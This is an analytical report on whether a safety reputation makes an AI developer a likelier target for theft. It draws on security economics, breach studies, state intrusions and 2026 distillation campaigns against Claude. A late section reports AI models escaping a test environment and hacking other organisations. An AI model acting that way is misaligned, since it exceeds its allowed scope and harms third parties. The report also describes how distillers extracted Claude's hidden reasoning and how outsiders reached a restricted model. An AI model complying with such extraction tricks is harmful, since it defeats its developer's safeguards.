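Finally, a reputation for safety might matter because a developer trying to look responsible reveals more about what it has. Most people who use the internet escape serious attack partly because criminals can't tell which of them are worth attacking. Florêncio and Herley's *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) points out that knowing a dog's name may occasionally open its owner's bank account, but learning the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth. Herley's *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* argues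 that attackers who put effort into each victim need value to be visible and concentrated among a few targets.

Frontier AI developers hold highly visible, concentrated value. Potential thieves already know who these companies are, so they learn very little from a high safety ranking. Details about the models are more useful to them. A thief who reads a report that an unreleased model is unusually good at hacking learns what to look for and when a theft would be worth most. Developers with weaker safety reputations publish such reports too, so the danger comes from the disclosure rather than the reputation.

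### When thieves go elsewhere

So far, the thief has had only one company to attack. In the model Bier built with the economists Santiago Oliveros and Larry Samuelson, a defender has several sites to protect and the attacker picks one. The attacker can see how well each site is protected, but the defender doesn't know which sites the attacker values most. The attacker multiplies each site's value by the chance of success and attacks the site with the highest result. Protecting one site therefore makes an attack on the others more likely. A defender can even protect a minor site too well, if that sends the attacker to a more important one.

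The same thing can happen with two AI developers. Suppose each has a model worth 100 to a thief and a defence of 25, so the thief expects a profit of 25 from attacking either. If one raises its defence to 36, the expected profit from attacking it falls to 16, so the thief attacks the other. The developer that spent the extra 11 is now safe, but the thief still has the same one-in-two chance of getting a frontier model.

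The second company will probably respond by improving its own defence. Bier calls this a "security race", in which separate defenders spend more in total than a single defender of all the sites would, because part of their spending only shifts danger to their neighbours. In that model the extra spending is wasteful. It may be less wasteful among AI developers, whose own losses give them too little reason to protect the public. A race to avoid being the easiest victim could bring their defences closer to the level the public needs.

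In such a race, an endorsement that makes a company's models more valuable means the company needs a stronger defence. If the endorsement raises their value to 144 while a rival's stays at 100, the company needs a defence of 49, almost twice the rival's 25, to give a thief no reason to prefer it. If reputation alone raises the value to 105, a defence of about 27.5 is enough. A reputation that has no effect on the models could therefore decide which company a thief attacks if the two were otherwise equal, but a modest difference in security would outweigh it.

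Bier also considered attackers who strike only if the expected gain exceeds the value of doing something else, such as attacking another defender. Better defence can then make some attackers give up, as well as sending others to different targets. The best evidence on how many attacks are prevented and how many are moved elsewhere comes from car theft.

### Hidden and visible protection

Lojack is a radio transmitter hidden in a car that helps the police find the car after a theft. In the United States, nothing on the outside shows which cars have one. Ayres and Levitt studied its effects in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution* and contrasted it with visible precautions, such as barbed wire and deadbolts, which may just send criminals to people without them. If thieves can't tell which cars have the transmitter, they have to be more careful about stealing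 any car.

*Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that car theft fell by 50% in Boston, 35% in Newark and almost 20% in the Los Angeles area after Lojack arrived. Other things may have contributed, but Ayres and Levitt attributed a substantial part of the reduction to the device, even though very few drivers had bought it.

In Mexico, Ford installed Lojack in certain new models in certain states, and its dealers advertised which ones, so thieves knew which cars to avoid. Gonzalez-Navarro (2013), in *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft*, found that the risk of theft fell by 48% for the protected cars and that 18% of that reduction shifted to unprotected cars of the participating models, so most of the prevented thefts did not reappear elsewhere. An earlier working paper, Gonzalez-Navarro (2008), *Deterrence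 and Displacement in Auto Theft*, had estimated that thefts in neighbouring states replaced most of those that Lojack prevented. In that paper, the increase was strongest for the same models in nearby states, and thefts in distant states did not change significantly. The estimated size of the shift evidently depends a good deal on the analysis.

AI developers could see a larger shift than this, because a spy with orders to get a frontier model may be less willing than a car thief to give up. If attackers do move to other companies, the Mexican pattern suggests they would mostly choose those with the most similar models, which for Anthropic means OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

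The contrast between the two countries also matters for what a developer announces. A developer that advertises strong security may protect itself partly at its rivals' expense, while hidden measures could protect the rivals too. If thieves knew that some developers kept convincing fake weights on their servers, but not which ones, they would have to doubt whatever they stole from any developer. But in Bier's basic model, the defender does better by announcing its defences, because an attacker who knows about them will choose a less damaging target or give up.

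Displacement matters less for measures that protect every potential target. Powell (2007), in *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources*, compared protecting individual sites with spending on border defence, intelligence or counterterrorism, which protects all the sites if it succeeds. The equivalent for AI would be a government identifying and disrupting a group of thieves before they reach any developer.

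### The least protected developer

A thief who wants help with a single terrible act, or a company that is two years behind, may be content to steal any model close to the frontier. Bier imagined a technology that could make a building invulnerable but cost so much that only buildings of more than 100 storeys had it. Terrorists could then attack a 99-storey building, and the public would be hardly any safer. Similarly, a thief who finds the leading developer well guarded can settle for a model that is a few months older or slightly less able.

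In the extreme case, the models are perfect substitutes and only defence matters. *Nash Equilibria for Weakest Target Security Games with Heterogeneous Agents* (Johnson, Grossklags and colleagues, 2011) studies a game of this kind, in which the attacker always hits only whoever has spent least on protection. No fixed set of spending levels is stable. If nobody spends anything, one player can escape by spending a token amount. If all spend the same positive amount, they are equally exposed, so any of them could save money by spending nothing and being attacked anyway. If some spend more than others, a better-protected player can spend slightly less and still not be the weakest.

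The cheapest outcome for the group in this game is to choose a "sacrificial lamb", the player with the least to lose, and leave it exposed while the others spend almost nothing. This would be a terrible policy for frontier AI, because even if the other developers kept their own weights, the thief would have a frontier model to use against anyone. The public's safety depends on the security of the least protected company whose model is good enough for the thief's purpose.

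A developer's reputation for safety has little influence on a thief who would accept any frontier model. The reputation could even help the developer if its supporters pay for better security and its rivals don't keep up. But the thief could then steal a rival's model instead, so the public would gain less protection than the developer.

### Why states don't fit the model well

The arithmetic above applies to attackers who stop when an attack is no longer profitable, which Herley assumes only of criminals who are after money. An intelligence service spends government money on targets the government chooses, and it doesn't have to earn the money back. Its leaders may value a stolen model for reasons that can't be measured in money, such as not falling behind a military rival.

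We can try to represent such an attacker by making the prize very large. If *V* is 10,000 and the developer's defence is 25, the state succeeds 95% of the time. Quadrupling the defence to 100 lowers this only to 90%. With the defence at 25, raising the value by 44%, as the endorsement did in the earlier example, increases the chance from 95% to about 96%. Neither the endorsement nor an ordinary increase in security makes much difference against an attacker this determined, and only a vastly larger defence would.

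But even with a very large *V*, the attacker in Bier's model can strike only one target, perhaps because the attack uses up its resources or leads to its capture. A state can attack every frontier developer at once and keep trying for years. The SolarWinds intruders, for example, entered many organisations through a single corrupted product. Displacement is a much smaller concern with such an attacker, because one company's strong security does not divert the attacker to a company it would otherwise have left alone.

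Even states have only so many skilled people, and they risk revealing an unknown software flaw when they use it. They also have to consider possible retaliation by the other government, which Bier includes among the costs of an attack. A government that adopts a developer as a national asset makes it more valuable to foreign spies, but may also make them more worried about retaliation. Private supporters can make the company more valuable to spies by improving its models, but they can't threaten anyone with sanctions.

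### Telling the two effects apart

If attackers care about capability, attacks should follow the best models. If they care about a safety reputation, attacks should follow the reputation even where the models are no better. The two explanations lead to different expectations in several situations:

| Situation | If capability attracts attacks | If a safety reputation attracts attacks |
|---|---|---|
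| A developer releases or is about to release a stronger model | Attacks on it increase | Little change |
| A developer gains a prominent endorsement but has no new model | Little change at first | Attacks on it increase soon afterwards |
| Two developers have similar models but different safety reputations | Both face similar attacks | The one known for safety faces more |
| Another company takes the lead in capability | Attacks move to the new leader | Attacks stay with the company known for safety |
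| Intruders get inside | They look for weights, training methods and unreleased models | They look for embarrassing records, or publicise the break-in |

The delay between an endorsement and a rise in attacks is particularly useful for identifying the cause. An attacker who wants to humiliate the safest developer can start the next day, but new researchers attracted by the endorsement take months or years to improve the company's models. If attacks rose only after the models improved, that would suggest the endorsement led to attacks by helping the company build more capable models. A change in which company has the most capable models is also a good test, provided the new leader is not the company known for safety.

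Capability and reputation should also attract different attackers. Capability should draw spies, industrial thieves and companies that want to copy a model through its outputs. Reputation should matter more to activists, hostile politicians and rivals who want to discredit the company. Many attacks by this second group would not show that spies care about reputation.

Even a clear difference in attack counts between two similar developers could mislead. A company that takes safety seriously may look harder for intruders and report more of what it finds, so it could appear to be attacked more often when it only detects and discloses more attacks. Zhuang and Bier showed that a target's defences can also increase or reduce attackers' effort. And a reputation for strong security could deter some thieves while the company's fame attracted others, leaving no visible difference between the two companies.

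A small effect would be impossible to detect in any case. In the example where reputation raised the prize from 100 to 105, the thief's chance of success rose from 50% to about 51%. Detecting that difference reliably would require the results of tens of thousands of comparable attacks on each company, including attacks nobody noticed.

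## What happened to other companies known for security or good conduct?

A few researchers have tested whether a good reputation attracts hackers, using data breaches at ordinary companies. In *Too Good to Be True*, D'Arcy, Adjerid and colleagues (2020) examined whether a company's record of social responsibility affects its chance of a breach. They combined public breach reports with outside assessors' ratings of company conduct over several years. The breach data covered 189 firms from 2005 to 2010, according to Roddel (2020), in *Firms perceived to fake social responsibility become targets for hackers, study shows*.

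The study scored a company's strengths and failings separately, so a company could have many of both. Companies with poor records were no more likely than others to be breached. Companies with strengths in areas peripheral to their business, such as philanthropy or recycling, were more likely to be breached, and the risk was higher if they also had serious failings elsewhere. UDaily's *Hackers target fake corporate social responsibility* quotes D'Arcy citing Walmart as a company accused of this combination, because it promoted its charitable and environmental work while critics faulted its low wages. Companies whose good conduct was part of their core business, such as those making environmentally friendly products, had fewer breaches.

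The researchers think some hackers, including disgruntled employees, punish hypocrisy. If the same is true in AI, a developer would be in most danger when hackers saw its safety work as cover for something they objected to. A developer whose caution visibly shaped what it built and released might even be safer than average. Anthropic could fall into either group, depending on who is judging. The people who signed November's statement against its safety branding would presumably put it in the first.

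The data record which companies suffered breaches, but the researchers inferred the hackers' motive. A company that spends on its image while neglecting its staff may also neglect its computers, which would produce the same pattern even if no hackers cared about hypocrisy. The study also ends in 2010, and breaches at retailers and banks may be a poor guide to the behavior of spies who want model weights.

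### Later studies disagree

Other researchers have used similar data and mostly found that good conduct protects a company or makes no difference. Lending, Minnick and Schorno (2018), in *Corporate Governance, Social Responsibility, and Data Breaches*, examined 271 American breaches from 2004 to 2012. Companies with better ratings for product safety or environmental conduct were less likely to be breached. Lending and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that this is because well-run companies are more willing to pay for security that brings no visible reward.

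*A Preemptive and Curative Solution to Mitigate Data Breaches* (Zhu, Tuo and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes how companies treat their primary stakeholders, the people they depend on most directly, from good works aimed at everyone else. The good works did nothing to prevent breaches. Companies that treated their primary stakeholders moderately well had fewer breaches than those that treated them badly, but treating them very well brought no further reduction.

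Two further studies contradict the finding that bad conduct does not make breaches more likely. *Corporate Social Irresponsibility and the Occurrence of Data Breaches* (Rezaee, Zhou and Bu, 2024) used 24,456 observations from 2005 to 2018 and found more breaches at companies with worse conduct. Failings towards employees tended to be associated with breaches from inside the company, while environmental failings tended to be associated with attacks from outside. *Focusing on the fundamentals?* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2024) studied listed American companies from 2005 to 2017 and found that faulty products raised the risk of a breach more than offences against wider social norms did.

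Xu and colleagues also found that good conduct often offsets the risk created by bad conduct, but that the risk goes up when both concern what the company sells. That exception best fits a frontier developer, which may be praised for safe models and criticised for dangerous ones. D'Arcy and colleagues, however, found a higher risk when the good works had little to do with the business. Both studies found a penalty for mixed conduct, but they disagree about when it applies, so they are weak support for any prediction about AI companies.

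The evidence is more consistent for activists who don't hack. *Good Firms, Good Targets* (King and McDonnell, 2015), a study of corporate boycotts, found that companies that cultivated a responsible image were more likely to become targets. Such an image raises expectations, so lapses are more noticeable, and campaigners get more attention by attacking a respected name. Both reasons apply to a developer known for safety, but they give reason to expect protests and bad publicity. Stealing a model takes skill and secrecy that a boycott doesn't require.

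Being well known seems to matter more than having a good reputation. *What is the Impact of Successful Cyberattacks on Target Firms?* (Kamiya, Kang and colleagues, 2018) analysed 188 successful attacks on 144 listed companies between 2005 and 2014. Larger companies, Fortune 500 members and companies with high stock-market valuations were more likely to be victims. *Risk Management Reputation and Cyber attacks*, which covers 307 attacks up to 2017, reports the same pattern. But large and famous companies also hold more data and have more computers to break into, so these results, like Anthropic's case, can't separate the effect of fame from the effect of being a valuable target.

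Kamiya and colleagues also found that companies with a board committee for risk were less likely to be attacked, after allowing for size, industry and other differences. Without those adjustments, the companies that suffered attacks were more likely than others to have such a committee. Banks and insurers, which often have these committees, explain much of that result. Similarly, if safety-minded AI developers suffer many attacks, the reason could be other differences between companies rather than their attention to safety.

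The baseline risk of attack is also low in all these studies. In the sample used by Kamiya and colleagues, a company had a 0.32% chance of a recorded attack in a given year. If a reputation for hypocrisy doubled that, the chance would still be only 0.64%. A frontier developer's base rate must be much higher, because it faces far more determined attackers than the average listed company, but nobody knows whether reputation would multiply it.

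### Oracle's "Unbreakable" campaign

In late 2001, the database software company Oracle began advertising its products as "unbreakable". Two years later its chief security officer, Mary Ann Davidson, said the slogan had made the company a target. According to Chapman's *Oracle unshakeable on unbreakable promise*, she reported that port scans of Oracle's network rose from 2,000 to 30,000 a week after the campaign began.

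A port scan is an automated check of which services on a computer respond to outside connections. Scans take almost no effort, one person can run thousands, and most never lead to an attempted break-in. A fifteenfold rise in scans may therefore come with a much smaller rise in serious attacks, or none.

The figure comes from one Oracle executive speaking at Oracle's own conference, and Oracle had paid for the reporter's trip. Davidson gave no dates for the two counts and no comparison with other companies. Internet worms such as Code Red, Nimda and Slammer spread between 2001 and 2003 by automatically probing huge numbers of computers, so scanning also increased on many networks whose owners had never boasted about security. Davidson also had a reason to tell the story, since she went on to argue that the slogan had forced the industry to build stronger software.

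Still, some people clearly took up the challenge. The British researcher David Litchfield disclosed a series of flaws in Oracle's products within months of the launch. Customers probably benefited, because Oracle could fix them.

Oracle had claimed that nobody could break its products, which anyone could disprove by breaking one. The nearest equivalent for an AI developer would be announcing that nobody can steal its weights. Claiming to be careful about AI is different, because a hacker who steals the developer's customer list hasn't shown that its models are dangerous.

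In 2011, Aaron Barr, chief executive of the small American security company HBGary Federal, told a newspaper that he had identified leading members of Anonymous, a loose collective of activist hackers. Anonymous broke into the company's systems almost at once and published tens of thousands of its emails, and Barr resigned within weeks. The company had little reputation to attack, and Barr's personal threat to the hackers better explains the break-in.

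### Five intrusions by states

Intelligence services have broken into several companies that were famous for security or technical skill. The attackers' motives are easier to identify in these cases than in attacks by anonymous hackers, because the victims and their governments investigated at length. The victims' accounts may still be biased, since a company that has just lost its secrets has an incentive to emphasize the attacker's skill over its own mistakes.

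**Google, 2009–10.** Google announced in January 2010 that intruders operating from China had stolen some of its intellectual property. It believed their main aim was to read the Gmail accounts of Chinese human rights activists. They got into only two accounts, where they reached only details such as subject lines. China's government denied involvement. In 2013, the *Washington Post* cited current and former US officials as saying that the intruders had also reached a database of surveillance court orders, from which China could have learned which of its agents the United States was watching.

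Google was then still known for the motto "Don't be evil", and it responded by ending its censorship of search results in China. But the intruders would have had to attack Google to get the activists' email, whatever its motto was. The same campaign, which security researchers named Operation Aurora, also hit at least 20 other large companies, by Google's count, including some in finance and chemicals. Few of them had any particular reputation for good conduct.

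RSA made SecurID, a small device that displays a changing code that employees enter with their password. Many defence contractors and government agencies relied on it. In March 2011, RSA disclosed that intruders had taken information about the product. They got in by emailing a few employees a spreadsheet that exploited a previously unknown flaw in Adobe's Flash software. In June, RSA confirmed that someone had used the stolen information in an attack on Lockheed Martin, the maker of the F-35 fighter, which said it had stopped the attack in time.

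RSA's chairman wrote to customers that the thieves most likely wanted a way to reach defence secrets and had little interest in money or public embarrassment. In 2012 the head of the US National Security Agency (NSA) told a Senate committee that China was responsible. The intruders targeted RSA to get into other companies that had bought its security products.

**Kaspersky, 2015.** Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, had exposed some of the most advanced government hacking tools ever found. In June 2015 it announced that it had discovered such a tool on its own network. It named the tool Duqu 2.0 because it closely resembled Duqu, an earlier spying tool. Kaspersky thought the intruders wanted to learn about its new products and current investigations, presumably to avoid detection. It had also found the tool at venues connected with the international negotiations over Iran's nuclear programme.

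Kaspersky did not attribute the intrusion to any government. The *New York Times* reported in 2017 that Israeli intelligence had broken into the company's network and seen Russian government hackers using Kaspersky's antivirus software to search customers' computers for American secrets. Kaspersky denied knowingly helping them. If the report is right, the intruders had another reason to be interested in the company, because its software could inspect files on a huge number of computers.

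**FireEye and SolarWinds, 2020.** FireEye was one of the companies that others called in after a serious break-in. In December 2020 it disclosed that a government's hackers had stolen the tools it used to test clients' defences, and that they had mainly looked for information about certain government customers. Its chief executive, Kevin Mandia, said the attack was tailored to FireEye. Five days later the company revealed that the hackers had got in through corrupted updates to SolarWinds' widely used network-management software. Up to 18,000 SolarWinds customers had received the updates, and the hackers had followed up on a small fraction of them, including several US government departments.

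In April 2021 the United States formally blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, for the SolarWinds attack. FireEye was one of many victims that the SVR had picked from a long list of SolarWinds customers, although the company's first account made it look singled out. The SVR chose to go further into FireEye than into most of those customers, and FireEye's government clients and hacking tools are enough to explain why.

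**Microsoft, 2023–24.** The same Russian group, which Microsoft calls Midnight Blizzard, began guessing passwords for Microsoft accounts in November 2023. It got into an old test account that lacked a second login step, and from there into the email of senior executives and of security and legal staff. Microsoft said the group was at first looking for what the company knew about it. The group then used secrets from the emails to reach some of Microsoft's source code. In April 2024 the US cybersecurity agency CISA warned that the group had also taken correspondence between Microsoft and federal agencies.

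Microsoft had a huge security business by then, but its reputation was far from spotless. That same month, a US government review board called its security culture inadequate after investigating a separate intrusion linked to China. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which is much less well known to the public, disclosed in January 2024 that Midnight Blizzard had also been reading some of its staff's email.

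| Company | Asset held | Access to others' systems | Reputation at the time | Motive stated by the victim or officials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Source code, email, surveillance orders | Activists' accounts | Excellent engineers; "Don't be evil" | Reading activists' email; possibly finding exposed agents |
| RSA | Secrets behind SecurID | Logins at defence contractors | Leading name in secure login | Reaching defence secrets |
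| Kaspersky | Research on government hacking tools | Antivirus on customers' computers | Highly skilled; suspected of ties to Moscow | Learning about its products and investigations |
| FireEye | Hacking tools, client information | Knowledge of clients' defences | The firm others called after a break-in | Information on government customers |
| SolarWinds | Control of its software updates | Networks of up to 18,000 customers | Little known outside IT departments | Espionage against its customers |
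| Microsoft | Email, source code | Software and cloud services used by governments | Large security business; under official criticism | Finding out what it knew about the intruders |

### Did reputation add anything?

In each of these cases, what the company held is enough to explain the attack, without considering its reputation. SolarWinds is the most useful comparison because the same Russian intelligence service attacked it and FireEye in the same campaign. Although FireEye was famous for security and SolarWinds was little known, the Russians put more work into SolarWinds because it gave them a way into thousands of other networks.

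Reputation did make these companies targets indirectly, by attracting customers whose secrets spies wanted. Defence contractors bought RSA's devices because they trusted the company, so a spy interested in fighter jets had to get past RSA's devices. FireEye had sensitive clients because of its good name. An AI developer that won government customers by seeming careful would become a more useful target in the same way, even if its models were no better than a rival's. This effect is separate from that of capability, and it occurs only if the reputation brings in customers with secrets to steal.

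States often attack suppliers to reach someone else. The spies who stole plans for the F-35 did it partly by breaking into less secure companies involved in the project, according to a 2024 talk by Jeffrey Ladish, a former member of Anthropic's security team who now runs the research organisation Palisade Research. In *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future*, Ladish and Heim call attacks on suppliers common practice and expect them to happen to AI developers' vendors too. A break-in at a well-guarded developer may therefore begin at a supplier with no public reputation.

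Kaspersky, FireEye and Microsoft also knew things about the intruders that most companies would not. A spy agency wants to know whether anyone has noticed its operations. AI developers that investigate how governments misuse their models will have similar information, and a safety-minded developer may do more of this work. The information would attract the agency even if the developer published nothing about it, but publishing tells the agency that the information exists.

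None of the intruders in these cases announced their break-ins. The public learned of them from the victims, and some intruders stayed inside for months. A spy who wanted to humiliate a company with a proud reputation would have acted more like the hackers who attacked Sony's film studio in 2014. They leaked five films and a spreadsheet that reportedly showed the salaries of some 6,000 employees. The FBI blamed North Korea, and Lending and colleagues describe the motive as Sony's film *The Interview*, a comedy about assassinating the country's leader.

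States do sometimes attack companies out of anger. But Sony was attacked because one of its films offended a particular government, not because of its general reputation. The closest parallel in AI would be a developer that publicly accuses a government or lobbies against its interests. Some safety-minded developers do that, but a less careful company that did the same would run the same risk.

Ladish and Heim add that a state acts on what it believes a technology is worth. A government that doesn't think AI is strategically important won't spend much on stealing it, even if AI is important, and a government that overrates a model may go to great lengths to steal it. Public praise could raise a government's estimate of a developer's models if it described the developer as the company on which the future depends. Praise for a careful testing policy seems much less likely to interest an intelligence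 service.

### The companies nobody remembers

These five cases are well known because the victims were already well known. Suppose there are 1,000 companies, 50 of them famous for security, and spies break into 10% of each group. That makes 5 famous victims and 95 others. If journalists cover all 5 famous victims and only 5 of the others, half the reported cases will involve companies famous for security, even though these are only 5% of companies and face the same risk as the rest.

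The real numbers may well be this lopsided. Most people who have heard of Operation Aurora could name Google and perhaps one or two of the other victims. Ladish and Heim cite a compilation of cases in which Chinese hackers targeted more than 100 American drone companies between 2011 and 2013. The public has never heard of most of those companies, but they all had drone technology. There must also be companies with excellent reputations that spies never tried to hack, or tried and failed, and these don't appear on lists of famous hacks.

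Skilled victims are also more likely to notice a break-in. FireEye uncovered the SolarWinds campaign after its staff questioned an unfamiliar phone registered to an employee's account. Government departments had been running the same corrupted software for months without noticing. If FireEye had missed it too, the public might have learned of the campaign much later or never, and FireEye would not be one of the famous victims. Ladish argued in his talk that most attacks by states are never detected. His evidence was that most of the targets named in leaked NSA records do not appear in public reports of break-ins.

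A fairer test would list the companies first and then count attacks on all of them. Kamiya and colleagues came close to this by comparing victims with tens of thousands of yearly records of publicly traded companies that had no known attack. But they had no data on failed attempts, so they couldn't distinguish a company with good defences from one that nobody tried to attack. They also counted only thefts of personal information, because American law generally requires companies to report those. Companies often don't have to report a theft of only designs or source code, and the theft of a model's weights would not have appeared in the study's data.

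## Has the AI developer known for safety been attacked more than its rivals?

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI are worth comparing because they all train frontier models in the United States but have different safety reputations. In the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index, Anthropic ranked first and xAI seventh out of nine. Between 2023 and 2026, Anthropic published much more about attacks on itself than the other three did. But OpenAI appears to have had more trouble with intruders and disloyal staff, and a US government list covering all four companies shows nearly as many Chinese firms copying OpenAI's models as copying Anthropic's.

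Some well-known security incidents at these companies don't belong in the comparison because the developer was not the victim. For example, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian spying operation that used Claude, Anthropic's family of models, against Ukrainian officials and drone makers. The evidence fitted public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, the group that had earlier broken into Microsoft. In this operation, the spies weren't trying to take anything from Anthropic.

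Developers' own models have also attacked other organisations. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says rogue AI agent attack hit other companies* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where programmers share models and code. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude got into other organisations' systems during hacking tests. These incidents help show how safe the models are, but they are not evidence that anyone singled out the developers for attack.

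### The campaigns to copy Claude

Most of the evidence concerns distillation, or copying a model through its outputs. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for about 150,000. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the three companies went through resellers that spread requests over many accounts. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with those of ordinary customers.

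All three wanted Claude's strongest abilities. MiniMax focused on writing software and using tools. Moonshot wanted those too, along with data analysis, computer vision and the ability to operate a computer. DeepSeek collected examples of reasoning and had Claude grade answers, and it could use those grades as rewards when training its own models. It also asked Claude to rewrite politically sensitive questions so they would pass Chinese censorship.

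Anthropic traced the campaigns through internet addresses, payment patterns and other account data, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It said other companies had seen some of the same activity, but outsiders can't check most of these claims.

According to ChinaTechNews' *Alibaba Faces Allegations of Stealing AI Capabilities from Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba, a much larger company, in June of using some 25,000 fake accounts to hold about 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June. It made the accusation to the leaders of the Senate Banking Committee.

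Anthropic's September report raised the numbers again. It described activity by seven Chinese companies since February and gave counts for five of them:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
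| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

The totals are hard to compare because they cover periods of very different lengths. DeepSeek's total was about half of Moonshot's, but its daily rate was more than three times as high.

Alibaba's two totals are also hard to reconcile without a sharp change around June. In the 45 days covered by the letter, it averaged about 640,000 exchanges a day. To reach 151 million by the end of July, it would have needed at least 122 million more in the remaining 56 days, or about 2.2 million a day. Either Alibaba copied Claude much faster after Anthropic complained to the Senate, or Anthropic later traced more accounts to it, or both happened.

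Much of the copying was meant to capture Claude's reasoning traces, the working that a model writes out before it answers. Anthropic hides the full traces because they are so useful for training another model. Alibaba made Claude write out its reasoning again by adding an instruction to every request. Moonshot and DeepSeek saved the coded references that Claude returns in place of its reasoning, then got Claude to turn them back into text in a new session.

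Moonshot and DeepSeek also secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude. In one case, Moonshot passed on surveillance footage from a user whom Anthropic thought was probably affiliated with the Chinese military. A Chinese intelligence service directing this work would be unlikely to send such material to an American company. The campaigns look more like commercial shortcuts than state espionage, although the Chinese government may have known about them.

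### What OpenAI, Google and xAI reported

OpenAI's trouble with distillation became public before Anthropic's. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* says that in 2024, Microsoft's security researchers saw people apparently connected with DeepSeek taking large amounts of data from OpenAI's models. On 12 February 2026, eleven days before Anthropic's first disclosure, OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions. According to The News, OpenAI also said they had written code to collect the outputs of American models automatically. OpenAI does not appear to have published counts for each campaign, as Anthropic has.

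On the same day, Google disclosed that someone had sent Gemini more than 100,000 prompts designed to make it reveal its reasoning, according to TechInformed. This is close to the number of exchanges that Anthropic first attributed to DeepSeek, but less than a hundredth of MiniMax's. Google blamed most such attempts on private firms and researchers seeking a competitive advantage. TechBriefly (2026) reported that the attempts seemed to come from around the world and that Google gave no further details about the suspects.

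xAI, which makes the Grok models, has left much less of a public record. Yusuf Mahmood told a House committee in April 2026 that Google, Anthropic and xAI had all accused Chinese companies of distillation attacks. His statement shows that xAI had complained, but not how often anyone tried to copy Grok.

A better comparison became possible in September, when three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. The agencies named six Chinese companies and the American models that each had copied since late 2024:

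| Chinese company | Claude (Anthropic) | GPT (OpenAI) | Gemini (Google) | Grok (xAI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Moonshot | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Alibaba | Yes | Yes | Not listed | Not listed |
| MiniMax | Yes | Not listed | Yes | Not listed |
| StepFun | Yes | Yes | Not listed | Not listed |
| Z.ai | Yes | Yes | Not listed | Not listed |
| **Total** | **6** | **5** | **3** | **2** |

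Of the six companies, only MiniMax is counted as having tried to copy Anthropic's models but not OpenAI's, and it may have tried to copy both. Anthropic's September report describes a reseller that MiniMax secretly ran through a shell company, apparently to collect conversations for training. The reseller offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. If Anthropic is right about the reseller's purpose, all six companies tried to copy both developers' models.

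Counting individual models puts OpenAI slightly ahead. In their entries for DeepSeek, Moonshot and StepFun, the agencies list 17 OpenAI models and 14 Anthropic models. Neither count measures how much anyone copied, since a company could send far more requests to one model than to another.

Some entries in the table are also odd. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 to train its R1 and V3 models between late 2024 and mid-2025. Both American models came out after that period, and DeepSeek had released R1 in January 2025. Perhaps the agencies meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but the dates still don't fit. The entry for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI gives away. The table is therefore better evidence of which developers the Chinese companies were interested in than of what they took and when.

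### What the accused companies answered

None of the six companies named by the agencies responded to requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, but a spokesman for the Chinese embassy called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development. Alibaba had also not replied when Chen and Zhang (2026) reported on the June letter in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, for the state-run *Global Times*. They quoted Tian Feng, a former dean of a research institute at the Chinese company SenseTime, who said that distillation was common throughout the industry and that Anthropic was trying to hold China back. In September, Anthropic also accused SenseTime of training on transcripts of Claude conversations it had bought from data vendors.

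Tian is right that distillation is an ordinary technique. Anthropic uses it to make smaller versions of its own models, and its complaint is about fake accounts and breaches of its terms. But it is much harder to establish whether a particular Chinese model owes its abilities to copying. In July 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported that researchers saw no evidence for the American claims about Kimi K3, and that some praised its technical innovations. The agencies later asserted that Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's report from the same month mainly describes Moonshot copying Opus, an older line of Claude models.

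Other critics thought Anthropic had no standing to complain, because AI companies had trained models on other people's writing without asking. Fortune (2026) quoted people mocking the company for this after the February disclosure. The study of data breaches by D'Arcy and colleagues suggests that perceived hypocrisy could motivate attacks on Anthropic, but nothing in these campaigns suggests that it did. MiniMax wanted Claude's coding ability and would presumably have wanted it whatever Anthropic's record.

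### How outsiders reached Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company would not release it to the public. It gave access to twelve named partners, including Apple and Microsoft, and about 40 other organisations to let them repair their software first. A small group of outsiders gained unauthorised access to the model the same day.

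Bloomberg broke the story on 21 April. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*, the group used a private Discord channel to look for information about unreleased AI models. Its members guessed Mythos's web address from how Anthropic had named earlier models. Someone working for one of Anthropic's contractors seems to have helped. The group kept using Mythos regularly and gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence that the access had affected its own systems or extended beyond the contractor's.

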